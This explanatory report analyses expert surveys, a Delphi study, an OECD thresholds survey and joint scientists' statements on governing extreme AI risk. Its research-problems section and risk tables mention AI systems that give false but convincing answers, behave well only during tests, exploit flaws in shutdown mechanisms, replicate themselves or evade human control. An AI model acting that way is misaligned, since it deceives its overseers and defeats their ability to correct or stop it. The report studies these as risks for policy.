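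Assuming that measures are carried out well may also have distorted the ranking, because it most favors the measures that are hardest to carry out. An audit needs skilled, independent auditors with tested methods, and the experts commented that such methods were lacking. A whistleblower law needs much less. If the team had asked about measures as governments and companies would actually implement them, audits could have lost more support than whistleblower protections. Some experts also probably didn't follow the instruction, since anyone who worries that companies will bias their own risk assessments is not assuming that companies carry them out well.

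Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure counts everyone who did not tick "not feasible", including those who answered "I don't know". Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility. "Feasible" refers only to scientific and technical understanding, so a measure could be feasible in this sense and still be too expensive for anyone to adopt.

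The team also warns against reading the scores as endorsements, since the experts did not weigh costs or side effects. Outside scrutiny scored well in this survey, and experts endorsed it in the 2023 one. Together, the two results are better evidence for it than either alone.

### Who answered

Six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of the people the team contacted. Roughly one in nine of the industry people contacted responded, compared with more than a quarter of everyone else. Most of the other respondents were academics (40.8% of the sample) or worked at nonprofits (39.5%). In the 2023 survey, by contrast, about half the respondents worked at AGI labs.

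The shortage of industry respondents matters most for feasibility, because people who build and release models know best what is hard to do. The team acknowledges this, and adds that academics and nonprofit staff may be more worried about AI than people in industry. It is less clear whether more industry respondents would have lowered the scores, since in 2023 lab staff supported risk assessments, capability evaluations and audits about as much as everyone else did.

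### How much would safety measures help?

The 2024 survey did not ask how much safety measures would reduce the danger. Saeri and colleagues, a team at MIT and the University of Queensland, did ask this, but only about safety efforts as a whole.

Between rounds of the Delphi study, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and the reasons given for them. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful person to sway the group, and repeated rounds help separate real disagreement from misunderstandings. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

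To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The team contacted some experts directly, and others volunteered. Universities were the most common employer, and only nine respondents said they worked at a frontier AI company. Of the respondents who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Many of the paper's 188 authors were also on the panel.

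The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030, so 15 points meant a 15% chance. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

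They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts in this area |
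|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

With mitigations in place, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The experts expected ordinary efforts to remove about half of the catastrophic risk in the areas that worried them most.

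Their comments suggest why. One expert called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it. Another wrote that cyberattacks would be "a permanent fixture of AI related risks". One expert expected pragmatic efforts to help only "by a relatively small amount" with AI that pursues its own goals.

### What the percentages can and can't support

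The team deliberately kept its description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because it thought a more specific one would steer the answers. It concedes that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured compulsory audits and another a few voluntary promises. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is an average over whatever they had in mind, so a government couldn't use it to decide what to do. It would also be wrong to combine the two studies and conclude that audits, for example, would produce that fall.

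The design alone was also likely to produce some reduction, because people who estimate a risk both with and without safety measures will tend to give a lower figure with them. The highest initial estimates fell furthest, which may mean that experts think those risks are easier to reduce, or only that those estimates had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their design.

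The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, though most people would consider the deaths far worse. Readers who take a "12% chance of catastrophe" to mean only mass death will misunderstand the result. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because a single disaster could involve several of the risks.

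These experts may not be good at forecasting. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated the areas they had chosen to work on. Only 34 of the 272 claimed expertise in environmental harm, for instance. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. They add that their results are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that loose standard would count 12% and 1.2% as consistent. The ranking of the risks and the direction of the change between scenarios seem more trustworthy than the percentages.

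### Who should act?

The panel also rated how responsible seven kinds of people and organisations were for dealing with each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Members of the public whom AI affects indirectly mostly had medians of 2 or 3, even though the panel considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

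One expert, comparing AI developers with social media platforms, wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are." But another, writing about discrimination, compared AI to a knife and thought that users should bear more of the responsibility than developers. This expert argued that manufacturers would end up making blunt knives if they had to answer for every stabbing.

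The scale combined an actor's duty to act, its skills and resources, and its part in causing the harm, so a high rating could rest on any of these. A government might score 5 because only it can pass a law, and a developer might score 5 because it built the dangerous model. The team accepts that rating these separately would have been more informative.

The website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes three policy implications to the experts: stronger controls, enforceable rules instead of reliance on voluntary action, and international coordination on some risks. Individual experts called for regulation in their comments, but the 272-person panel did not rate any of the three, which are mainly the research team's own conclusions. The team supports enforceable rules with a respectable economic argument that does not depend on the panel's views. A developer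 who slows down to work on safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so companies have a reason to do too little safety work.

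## Do experts still agree when asked about specific thresholds?

Experts broadly agree on what thresholds for advanced AI should be like and who should help set them. They agree much less on how to justify a particular number, how many levels there should be, and how strictly a threshold should bind a company. The main evidence is the thresholds survey, which Schuett and colleagues ran with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments. To answer questions about thresholds, people who favour a practice have to say when it should apply. The abstract statements in the 2023 survey mostly left that open.

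Around the time of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and 16 AI companies committed to setting risk thresholds, according to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

### How the survey and the consultation worked

The team invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 (43.8%) took part. A flow chart in the paper shows that 116 finished and 55 did not, which adds up to 171, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The 116 is probably right, because almost all the published percentages for gender, sector and country correspond to whole numbers of people out of 116.

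The 116 respondents were divided fairly evenly among academia (26%), the public sector (24%), the private sector (22%) and civil society (21%). Nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The 2023 sample, by contrast, leaned heavily towards lab staff.

Respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on the same scale from -2 to 2 as in 2023. Every question was optional. Between 158 and 161 people rated each statement about the qualities a threshold should have, but only 115 to 118 rated each statement about what to do after a breach. People who disliked the whole approach may have been the most likely to quit partway through, which would make the later scores somewhat too favourable.

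A public consultation ran alongside the survey from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could answer six open questions on the OECD's website, and 45 people did, at least three of whom also took the survey. Their answers include reasons, which ratings can't capture, but they don't measure public opinion because the participants were self-selected.

### Four types of threshold

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it doesn't directly measure what the model will be able to do.

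A capability threshold pairs a worrying ability with the safety measures that would be adequate for it. For instance, a company might decide that if a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it will release the model only with filters that block such requests and strong protection against theft. Such promises are also called if-then commitments. Some people use "capability threshold" for the ability alone and treat the safety measures as the response to crossing it.

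A red line is an ability that is unacceptable no matter what safety measures the developer adds. The paper's examples come from a March 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists. One example would bar AI systems from replicating or upgrading themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of a workshop at the AI Action Summit, cites as an example the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely.

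In principle, the four types can work together. A government decides how much risk is acceptable, researchers identify the abilities that would push risk above that level, developers test for those abilities, and the amount of training compute indicates which models to test first. The second step is the hardest. Workshop participants said it was difficult to translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold, and survey respondents gave only mild support to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (M = 0.56).

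### What most experts agreed on

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (mean score 1.56). They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46), that rest on explicit arguments (1.42) and that allow for uncertainty, for instance with a safety margin (1.38). They agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), defined in the questionnaire as updated periodically. The team concedes that "future-proof" and "enforceable", which appear in two of the five highest-scoring statements, may both have been ambiguous.

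Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (-1.43). They also rejected leaving thresholds to companies for now and handing them to governments later (-1.03), and they mildly opposed leaving them to governments alone (-0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They welcomed input from most groups, though they favored the public's input (0.66) less than that of academic institutions (1.43) or the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much.

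This preference for several parties fits the respondents' view of the incentives. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit (1.44).

The experts also agreed that training compute should not be the only basis for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They wanted companies to report breaches, most of all breaches of red lines.

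| If a model crosses a ... | Notify the board | Notify an independent public body | Notify the government | Pause development and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| capability threshold | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.83, if adequate safety measures are impossible |
| training compute threshold | not asked | 0.79 | 0.65 | not asked |

Telling the public about any breach scored 0.81, lower than telling a regulator about a crossed red line or capability threshold.

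### The role of computing power

The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. That statement had a mean of 0.28 and the largest standard deviation in the survey (0.97). Respondents were more favourable to using compute to select systems for closer examination (mean 0.68), and more favourable still to further risk assessments once a model has exceeded a compute threshold (mean 0.97). Some respondents apparently did not want compute thresholds but thought that, if they existed, crossing one should at least lead to more tests.

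In the consultation, 19 participants valued compute as a rough indicator of a model's abilities that is available before anyone builds or releases it, and 12 liked that it is a number. But 25 objected that it is a poor indicator of risk, and 14 that any figure soon goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less compute. One participant warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure". Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds to complement other types of threshold, while only three thought they were enough by themselves and four strongly opposed them.

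The worry about outdated figures now looks well founded. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer, so a threshold at that level would not have covered them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and could still cover many of them.

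People still disagree about what to measure instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss, among other measurements, to set common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

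### How to justify a number

Nearly everyone wanted thresholds to be justified, but no method of justifying a risk threshold got more than mild support. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits borrowed from other industries 0.61, and weighing costs against benefits 0.59. Respondents were neutral (-0.02) about inferring acceptable risk from the risks people already take, such as driving.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion would be hard to apply to AI. At the summit workshop, participants pointed out that frontier AI systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything, and that there is little data on past accidents. Without such data, nobody can say whether a model meets such a limit. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That supports starting the discussion early, but it does not supply the missing estimates. Survey respondents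 agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and more of them seemed to doubt that other industries' limits apply to AI (0.82) than wanted to borrow them.

Respondents viewed capability thresholds more favorably. They agreed that these thresholds should draw on threat models (1.05), which describe step by step how a capability could lead to harm. Support was weaker for using human uplift studies (0.61), which measure how much better people do a task with the help of an AI system. But respondents agreed that experts lack shared threat models for many risks (1.06), and that the limits of today's evaluations make capability thresholds hard to apply (1.21).

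Better data would settle only part of this. The OECD account calls thresholds "laden with value judgements" because setting one means deciding how safe is safe enough, and adds that expressing a threshold as a number can hide those judgements.

### How many levels?

The answers about the number of risk thresholds look contradictory at first. Respondents agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable and needs no further measures (0.91). Between these levels, they wanted companies to keep reducing risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90), a principle that safety regulators in other industries use. These answers imply two thresholds, but the statement that there should be two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks, scored 0.02.

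This may be partly because some people wanted more than two tiers (0.50). Many also had no firm view on two tiers, with 23.6% neutral and 9.3% answering "I don't know". The questions about how many compute thresholds there should be had the two highest shares of "I don't know" answers in the survey (13.7% and 12.4%). Respondents agreed more clearly that different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage, need different risk thresholds (1.22), which probably explains why they rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (-0.67).

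### What must a company do after a breach?

Experts seem to have agreed more on what companies should do when a model exceeds a threshold than Schuett and colleagues report. In their summary, they describe disclosure as the only point of agreement, but respondents also supported closer examination before deployment if a model exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), additional safety measures if it exceeds a capability threshold (1.23), and a pause if it crosses a red line (1.27). All three scored higher than public disclosure.

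The main uncertainty was about automatic consequences. One statement was that exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, because current risk estimates are unreliable. The mean response was 0.00. The main question is whether a rule based on a bad estimate is better than no rule. A company that can use its judgement can respond sensibly when the estimate is obviously wrong, but it can also convince itself to release a dangerous model, as respondents feared companies would.

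Respondents also hesitated to let capability thresholds decide whether development should pause (0.50), and their answers to this statement were among the most varied. They were more willing to demand a pause if the company could not put adequate safety measures in place (0.83).

### Differences between the private sector and everyone else

People from the private sector were less favourable to several rules. The team reports the gaps only where the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

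| Statement | Private sector (M) | Others (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute thresholds to identify systems for closer examination | -0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open-weight models | -0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.67 | 1.45 |
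| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | -0.08 | 0.70 |

These figures probably come from few people. All five private-sector means are exact multiples of 1/12 and all the others are exact multiples of 1/33, as expected if the team compared 12 people with 33, though about 25 people from the private sector finished the survey. The five gaps are also the largest the team found among 98 statements, and such extremes tend to shrink in repeat studies.

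If the gaps are real, self-interest could explain the first three, since each rule would mean more work or scrutiny for companies. It is a less obvious explanation for the fourth. People in industry may know better what evaluations can do, or may be too confident in their own tests. The "private sector" category is also broad, covering consultancies as well as AI developers.

### Does agreement fall as questions become more specific?

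Some statements in the thresholds survey resemble statements in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* closely enough to compare.

| 2023 survey | M | Thresholds survey | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before deployment | 1.80 | Accredited third parties should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | Pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
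| Register large training runs with a state actor | 1.06 | Notify the government if a model exceeds a training compute threshold | 0.65 |
| Repeat the risk assessment after significant updates | 1.14 | Check thresholds whenever a new version comes out | 1.30 |
| Notify a state actor before deploying powerful models | 0.90 | Notify the government if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.04 |

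Agreement was lower in the first three pairs and slightly higher in the last two, though those two rises could be due to chance. At first sight, this gives some support to the 2023 team's suspicion that its abstract wording had raised agreement.

But the surveys had different respondents as well as different questions. The 2023 team mostly chose specialists in the risks of advanced AI, whereas the thresholds team drew on a broad policy network with many civil servants. The later group gave lower scores to broad principles too. Its most popular statement, the very general one about outside verification, would have come only 18th in 2023. The surveys were also nearly a year and a half apart. Because of these differences, nobody can say how much of the drop comes from the wording.

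Comparing answers within the thresholds survey avoids most of this problem, because mostly the same people gave them. Agreement within that survey often fell when a statement added detail.

- Outside verification scored 1.56 as a principle and 1.28 when accredited third parties were to do it. It scored 0.46 when the auditors could be accredited or unaccredited.
- Panels of several parties scored 1.08. A particular division of labour, in which governments might set outer limits and companies the individual thresholds, scored -0.03.
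- The demand that thresholds be justified scored 1.42, and the most popular way of justifying a risk threshold 0.63.

The third comparison exaggerates the effect. Someone who wants a justification but believes only in cost-benefit analysis will rate the other methods low, so each method is likely to score lower than the general demand for a justification, even if everyone supports at least one method. The team also didn't design the questionnaire to test wording, and with 98 statements it is easy to find pairs that fit a theory.

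In other pairs of statements, the more specific one had more support. Support for a pause rose from 0.50 to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company had no adequate safety measures. Support for red lines was 0.93 when the statement was about using them to decide whether development should pause, and 1.27 when it was about actually pausing after a model crosses one.

The kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount. Support for a rule was higher when the details limited it to clearly dangerous cases, and lower when they specified who decides or by what method. Legislators who want to keep the experts' agreement might therefore start with narrow triggers, such as a crossed red line. They would still have to choose institutions and numbers, and those choices would be contentious.

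### Are thresholds the right tool at all?

The survey never asked this directly. The team concedes that the survey may have implied that the answer is yes, and that its questions on compute and capabilities may have suggested that thresholds should concern a model's properties. The consultation had a similar slant. Its OECD launch page stated that "Risk thresholds can help" before asking for readers' views, though it also mentioned the criticism that existing compute figures are somewhat arbitrary.

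A few respondents objected that the questionnaire assumed more capable systems are always riskier. Others said its focus on single models left little room for the risks of larger systems or of several AI systems interacting. Four said the fixed answers did not suit people who rejected the underlying assumptions. A respondent could disagree with a statement because the proposed threshold was too strict, because it was too lax, or because there should be no threshold, and all three answers would look the same.

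The same doubt came up when the team presented its first results to an expert group in November 2024. According to the meeting summary published by the OECD (2025), participants wanted more thought given to whether and when thresholds are appropriate. They compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense because the danger rises substantially above a certain speed. If the danger from AI depends mainly on who uses a model and for what, no single measurement of the model will have a point above which the danger rises in this way.

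## What have scientists recommended in joint papers and statements on extreme AI risk?

In joint papers and statements since 2023, scientists have asked AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also want governments to be ready to halt development and to require developers to show that powerful systems are acceptably safe. These texts don't report the level of support for each recommendation, because scientists can only sign the text as a whole.

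In 2023, senior AI researchers widely endorsed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, quote it in *The Problem*. The statement doesn't recommend specific measures such as audits or licences, which can make a text easier for many people to sign. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others, is far more specific, with more than a dozen recommendations.

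### From preprint to *Science* paper

Bengio and Hinton are computer scientists and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Their co-authors include a third winner, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They also include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, and several scholars of law and public policy.

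*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) set out a first version of the recommendations on 24 October, eight days before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The journal *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit in Seoul. Both releases were presumably timed to precede the summits. In the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, co-author Philip Torr called for governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

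None of the preprint's 24 authors listed an AI company as an affiliation, and 14 worked at four universities: Toronto, Berkeley, Oxford and Tsinghua. But some had ties to industry. In the final version, Bengio and colleagues disclose that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield advised OpenAI until 2023 and that Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell joined as the 25th author after the preprint.

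The authors changed their advice considerably in those seven months.

| Subject | Preprint, October 2023 | *Science*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research problems | One list of five | Nine, in two groups |
| Rules tied to capabilities | Safety standards that depend on what a model can do | Policies that take effect automatically at capability milestones |
| Outside access to models | Regulators, before deployment | External auditors, from the start of development |
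| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On developers, who must make a safety case |
| Liability | Harms a developer could foresee and prevent | Also foreseeable harms from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict |
| Exceptionally capable systems | Governments ready to license and pause development | Also ready to halt deployment and restrict the systems' autonomy |

The first version already included the demand for a third of research budgets and the call for if-then commitments. The burden of proof was added gradually. A revised preprint included one new sentence that made companies responsible for showing that their plans keep risk acceptably low, and by May 2024 this had become a separate recommendation.

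### A third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues want major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". They call this comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but don't show how they arrived at the figure. A company that spent a third of its budget on safety and the rest on making its models more capable would spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety.

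They argue for a large increase because safety research lags far behind. According to an estimate in the University of Oxford press release, only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. That is a good reason to spend much more, but it doesn't show that a third is better than, for example, a fifth. Publications are also a poor guide to budgets, since companies don't publish all their work. Hadfield thought a third "should be the minimum".

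A company could also meet the target partly by relabelling work it would do anyway, such as making a chatbot more reliable for paying customers, which is arguably safety work. The paper's list of research problems gives some idea of what should count, but anyone checking a company's accounts would need a much stricter definition.

The authors suggest that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments in addition to ordinary grants. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product that doesn't exist yet, which gives companies a reason to develop it.

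### Nine research problems in two groups

The first group of problems concerns how to make AI systems reliably safe.

- *Oversight and honesty.* More capable systems are better at exploiting weak tests, for instance by giving false but convincing answers.
- *Robustness.* AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.
- *Interpretability and transparency.* Developers mostly test large models by trial and error because they don't understand how the models work inside.
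- *Inclusive development.* Developers need ways to reduce bias and take account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect.
- *Emerging challenges.* Future systems may fail in ways that researchers have seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as exploiting flaws in a shutdown mechanism to pursue a goal.

Solving the second group of problems would help governments regulate AI and would limit the damage if safety measures fail. The four problems in this group are testing for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model is inclined to use them, assessing risk to society as a whole, and building defences against attacks that use AI. Testing a model's inclinations is difficult because the model may behave well only during tests.

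Bengio and colleagues separate these problems from ordinary AI research because they don't expect larger models to solve them. A bigger model is usually more capable, but may not be easier to understand or control. The researchers concede that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. This uncertainty is much of the reason for their second set of proposals, which are about government.

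### Rules that take effect automatically

Bengio and colleagues propose that governments name AI capability milestones in advance and attach requirements to each one. Strict requirements would apply automatically if AI advanced quickly, and would relax if progress slowed. These policies could be acceptable to people who expect slow progress and tend to see strict rules as a needless burden, as well as to people who expect fast progress and fear that legislators will act too late.

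Suppose a law required any model able to break into well-defended networks without human help to have security that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Developers would have to do little beyond testing until such a model appeared, whether that happened next spring or in ten years. The security requirement would then apply at once, without a new vote.

Such a law works only if someone notices that a model has reached the milestone. Because today's tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous capability, the authors want large safety margins. But with large margins, the strict rules apply well before a model is dangerous, which makes the bargain less attractive to people who expect slow progress. It is also unclear what "relax" means in practice, since a model that has reached a milestone doesn't lose the capability when progress slows.

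An if-then commitment has the same logic, but a company makes it voluntarily. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends that the big AI companies publish such commitments promptly, to cover the time until regulations are complete. The commitments should be detailed, and outsiders should scrutinise them. Regulators could then draw on the best ones when they write standards for everyone.

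A company can withdraw or rewrite a promise like this when it becomes expensive to keep, which is a good reason to treat it as a stopgap. In the press release, Russell more bluntly called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". That fairly describes the paper's long-term aim, but leaves out that he and his co-authors also asked companies for voluntary commitments in the meantime.

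### What should governments be able to see?

Bengio and colleagues want regulators to monitor model development and supercomputer use, and to require whistleblower protections and incident reporting, because governments can't respond to capabilities they don't know about. Developers would also have to register key information about their frontier systems.

The most demanding item is access for external auditors, who would be allowed to work on site, examine a model's internal workings and fine-tune it (train it a little further). A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusal. Auditors who could only type questions into the finished product might never discover that ability.

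The preprint had recommended giving regulators access before deployment. Access from the start of development also covers dangers that arise earlier, for instance if someone steals an unreleased model or if the developer uses it internally. But more outsiders would then handle valuable and possibly dangerous technology, so the auditors would themselves need very good security.

All this would require well-funded institutions with technical experts. The University of Oxford compares the annual budgets of the US AI Safety Institute ($10 million) and the US Food and Drug Administration ($6.7 billion). The FDA oversees a vast range of foods, drugs and medical devices, but the 670-fold gap still shows how small the government's effort on AI was in 2024.

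"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends that governments avoid burdening small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and focus oversight on the few most powerful systems.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. The developer identifies possible hazards, describes the measures against them, and makes claims that others can test. Companies already write safety cases for aviation, medical devices and defence software.

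The burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence is inconclusive. In that case, a company can release its model if a regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, but must wait if the company has to prove that the model is acceptably safe.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for putting this burden on developers. Tests can easily miss problems, so finding no evidence of danger isn't strong evidence of safety. Governments may not be able to build enough expertise quickly, whereas developers already know their own systems well. People who disagree about the future of AI should also be able to accept safety cases, because they are easy to make for systems that can't do much and would take more work as capabilities grow.

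If tests can't reliably rule out dangerous capabilities, a strict demand for a safety case might amount to a ban on the most capable systems until the science improves. The scientists would probably accept that, since they think developers shouldn't build such systems without adequate protections, but a company could reasonably object that the government was asking for something nobody knew how to provide. Russell expected companies to complain that "regulation stifles innovation" and called this ridiculous, because sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. His comparison shows that AI was lightly regulated, but it doesn't answer the objection that the necessary methods don't exist yet.

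Developers also have an interest in making their systems look safe. To counter this, the paper recommends that governments set the limits on acceptable risk, have experts and outside auditors check each case, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if their claims prove false.

The University of Oxford's press release overstates this recommendation by describing the authors as wanting companies to demonstrate that their systems "cannot cause harm", a standard no car or medicine could meet. The paper's standard is that risks stay within acceptable limits.

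### Liability, licences and the power to halt development

"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" recommends making developers and owners of frontier models legally responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The *Science* version explicitly includes harms that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict. Otherwise, a company that understood its model poorly could claim it had foreseen nothing, and would be better off than a company that had studied its model carefully.

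Paying damages after the event is little use against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or kill the people who might sue. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control, Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to:

- license their development
- restrict their autonomy in important social roles
- halt their development and deployment if worrying capabilities appear
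- control who has access to them
- require security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

These measures would last until adequate protections were ready. The authors asked governments to build the capacity to impose a halt, but not to impose one in 2024.

Some researchers would go much further. In *The Problem*, MIRI researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. On that view, it would be reckless to wait for worrying capabilities before stopping, because the first clear sign of them might come too late. The two groups disagree largely about whether warning signs will appear while people can still act on them. The plan in the *Science* paper depends on such signs appearing, which its authors cannot guarantee.

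### What does "consensus" mean here?

Bengio and colleagues call their paper a consensus paper and also write that the field lacks consensus. Both can be true because the 25 coauthors agreed with each other and hoped to persuade the rest of the field. But Russell called it "a consensus paper by leading experts" in the press release, which could easily give the impression that most experts hold these views.

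Bengio and colleagues also changed what they claimed to agree on between versions. In the abstract of another version of the preprint, they "express a consensus" about the risks and then "call for" governance measures and a shift in funding. This wording limits the consensus to the risks and presents the measures as a proposal. In the later versions, "consensus" describes the whole paper.

A signature shows that a person accepted the text enough to be publicly associated with it, but not how strongly they support each item. For instance, the 25-author paper recommends incident reporting and the registration of frontier systems in the same sentence, without suggesting that either matters more. Respondents to the 2023 survey, by contrast, supported incident reporting much more strongly than registration. The paper's 25 authors may have had similar preferences, but the paper doesn't record them.

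People can also sign the same text for different reasons. In the University of Oxford press release, Harari warned that AI might escape human control and endanger the species. Torr said one of the biggest immediate risks was that governments and companies would use AI to control society. Frank Hutter, a computer scientist, wanted more AI research and a low barrier to entry for research on less capable open-source systems. Sheila McIlraith, also a computer scientist, wanted countries to restrict AI by treaty, as they have restricted nuclear and biological weapons. All four could support outside audits, but they might well disagree about a particular licensing law, especially one that gave a government broad powers.

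Readers also can't see who refused to sign. Unlike the 2023 survey, the *Science* paper doesn't report how many people were invited, so nobody outside the group can tell whether it was 30 or 300, or which items led others to decline.

Kahneman died shortly before the paper came out, and some readers objected online that he could not have consented to the final text. Someone involved in the paper replied that he had approved the version after peer review, before the journal's editorial comments, and so had approved everything of substance. According to another reply, the other authors probably didn't separately approve the last edits either. The objection therefore seems minor in his case, but it does raise the question of whether a listed author wrote some of the paper or merely endorses it. The paper has 25 authors and runs four pages in *Science*, so most of the names probably serve mainly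 as endorsements.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all co-wrote the *Science* paper, also started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Participants signed a joint statement at each of the five meetings so far: Oxford (October 2023), Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026). The signatories vary; according to the participant profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao signed the first three statements, while Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice but not the one from Oxford.

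In Oxford in 2023, scientists asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that Russell leads. They asked government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The preprint had also proposed a third, but for safety and "ethical use" together, so the Oxford request to companies was somewhat stricter. The signatories also wanted a global network of safety research and governance institutions, registration of models above a certain capability level, independent audits, and red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

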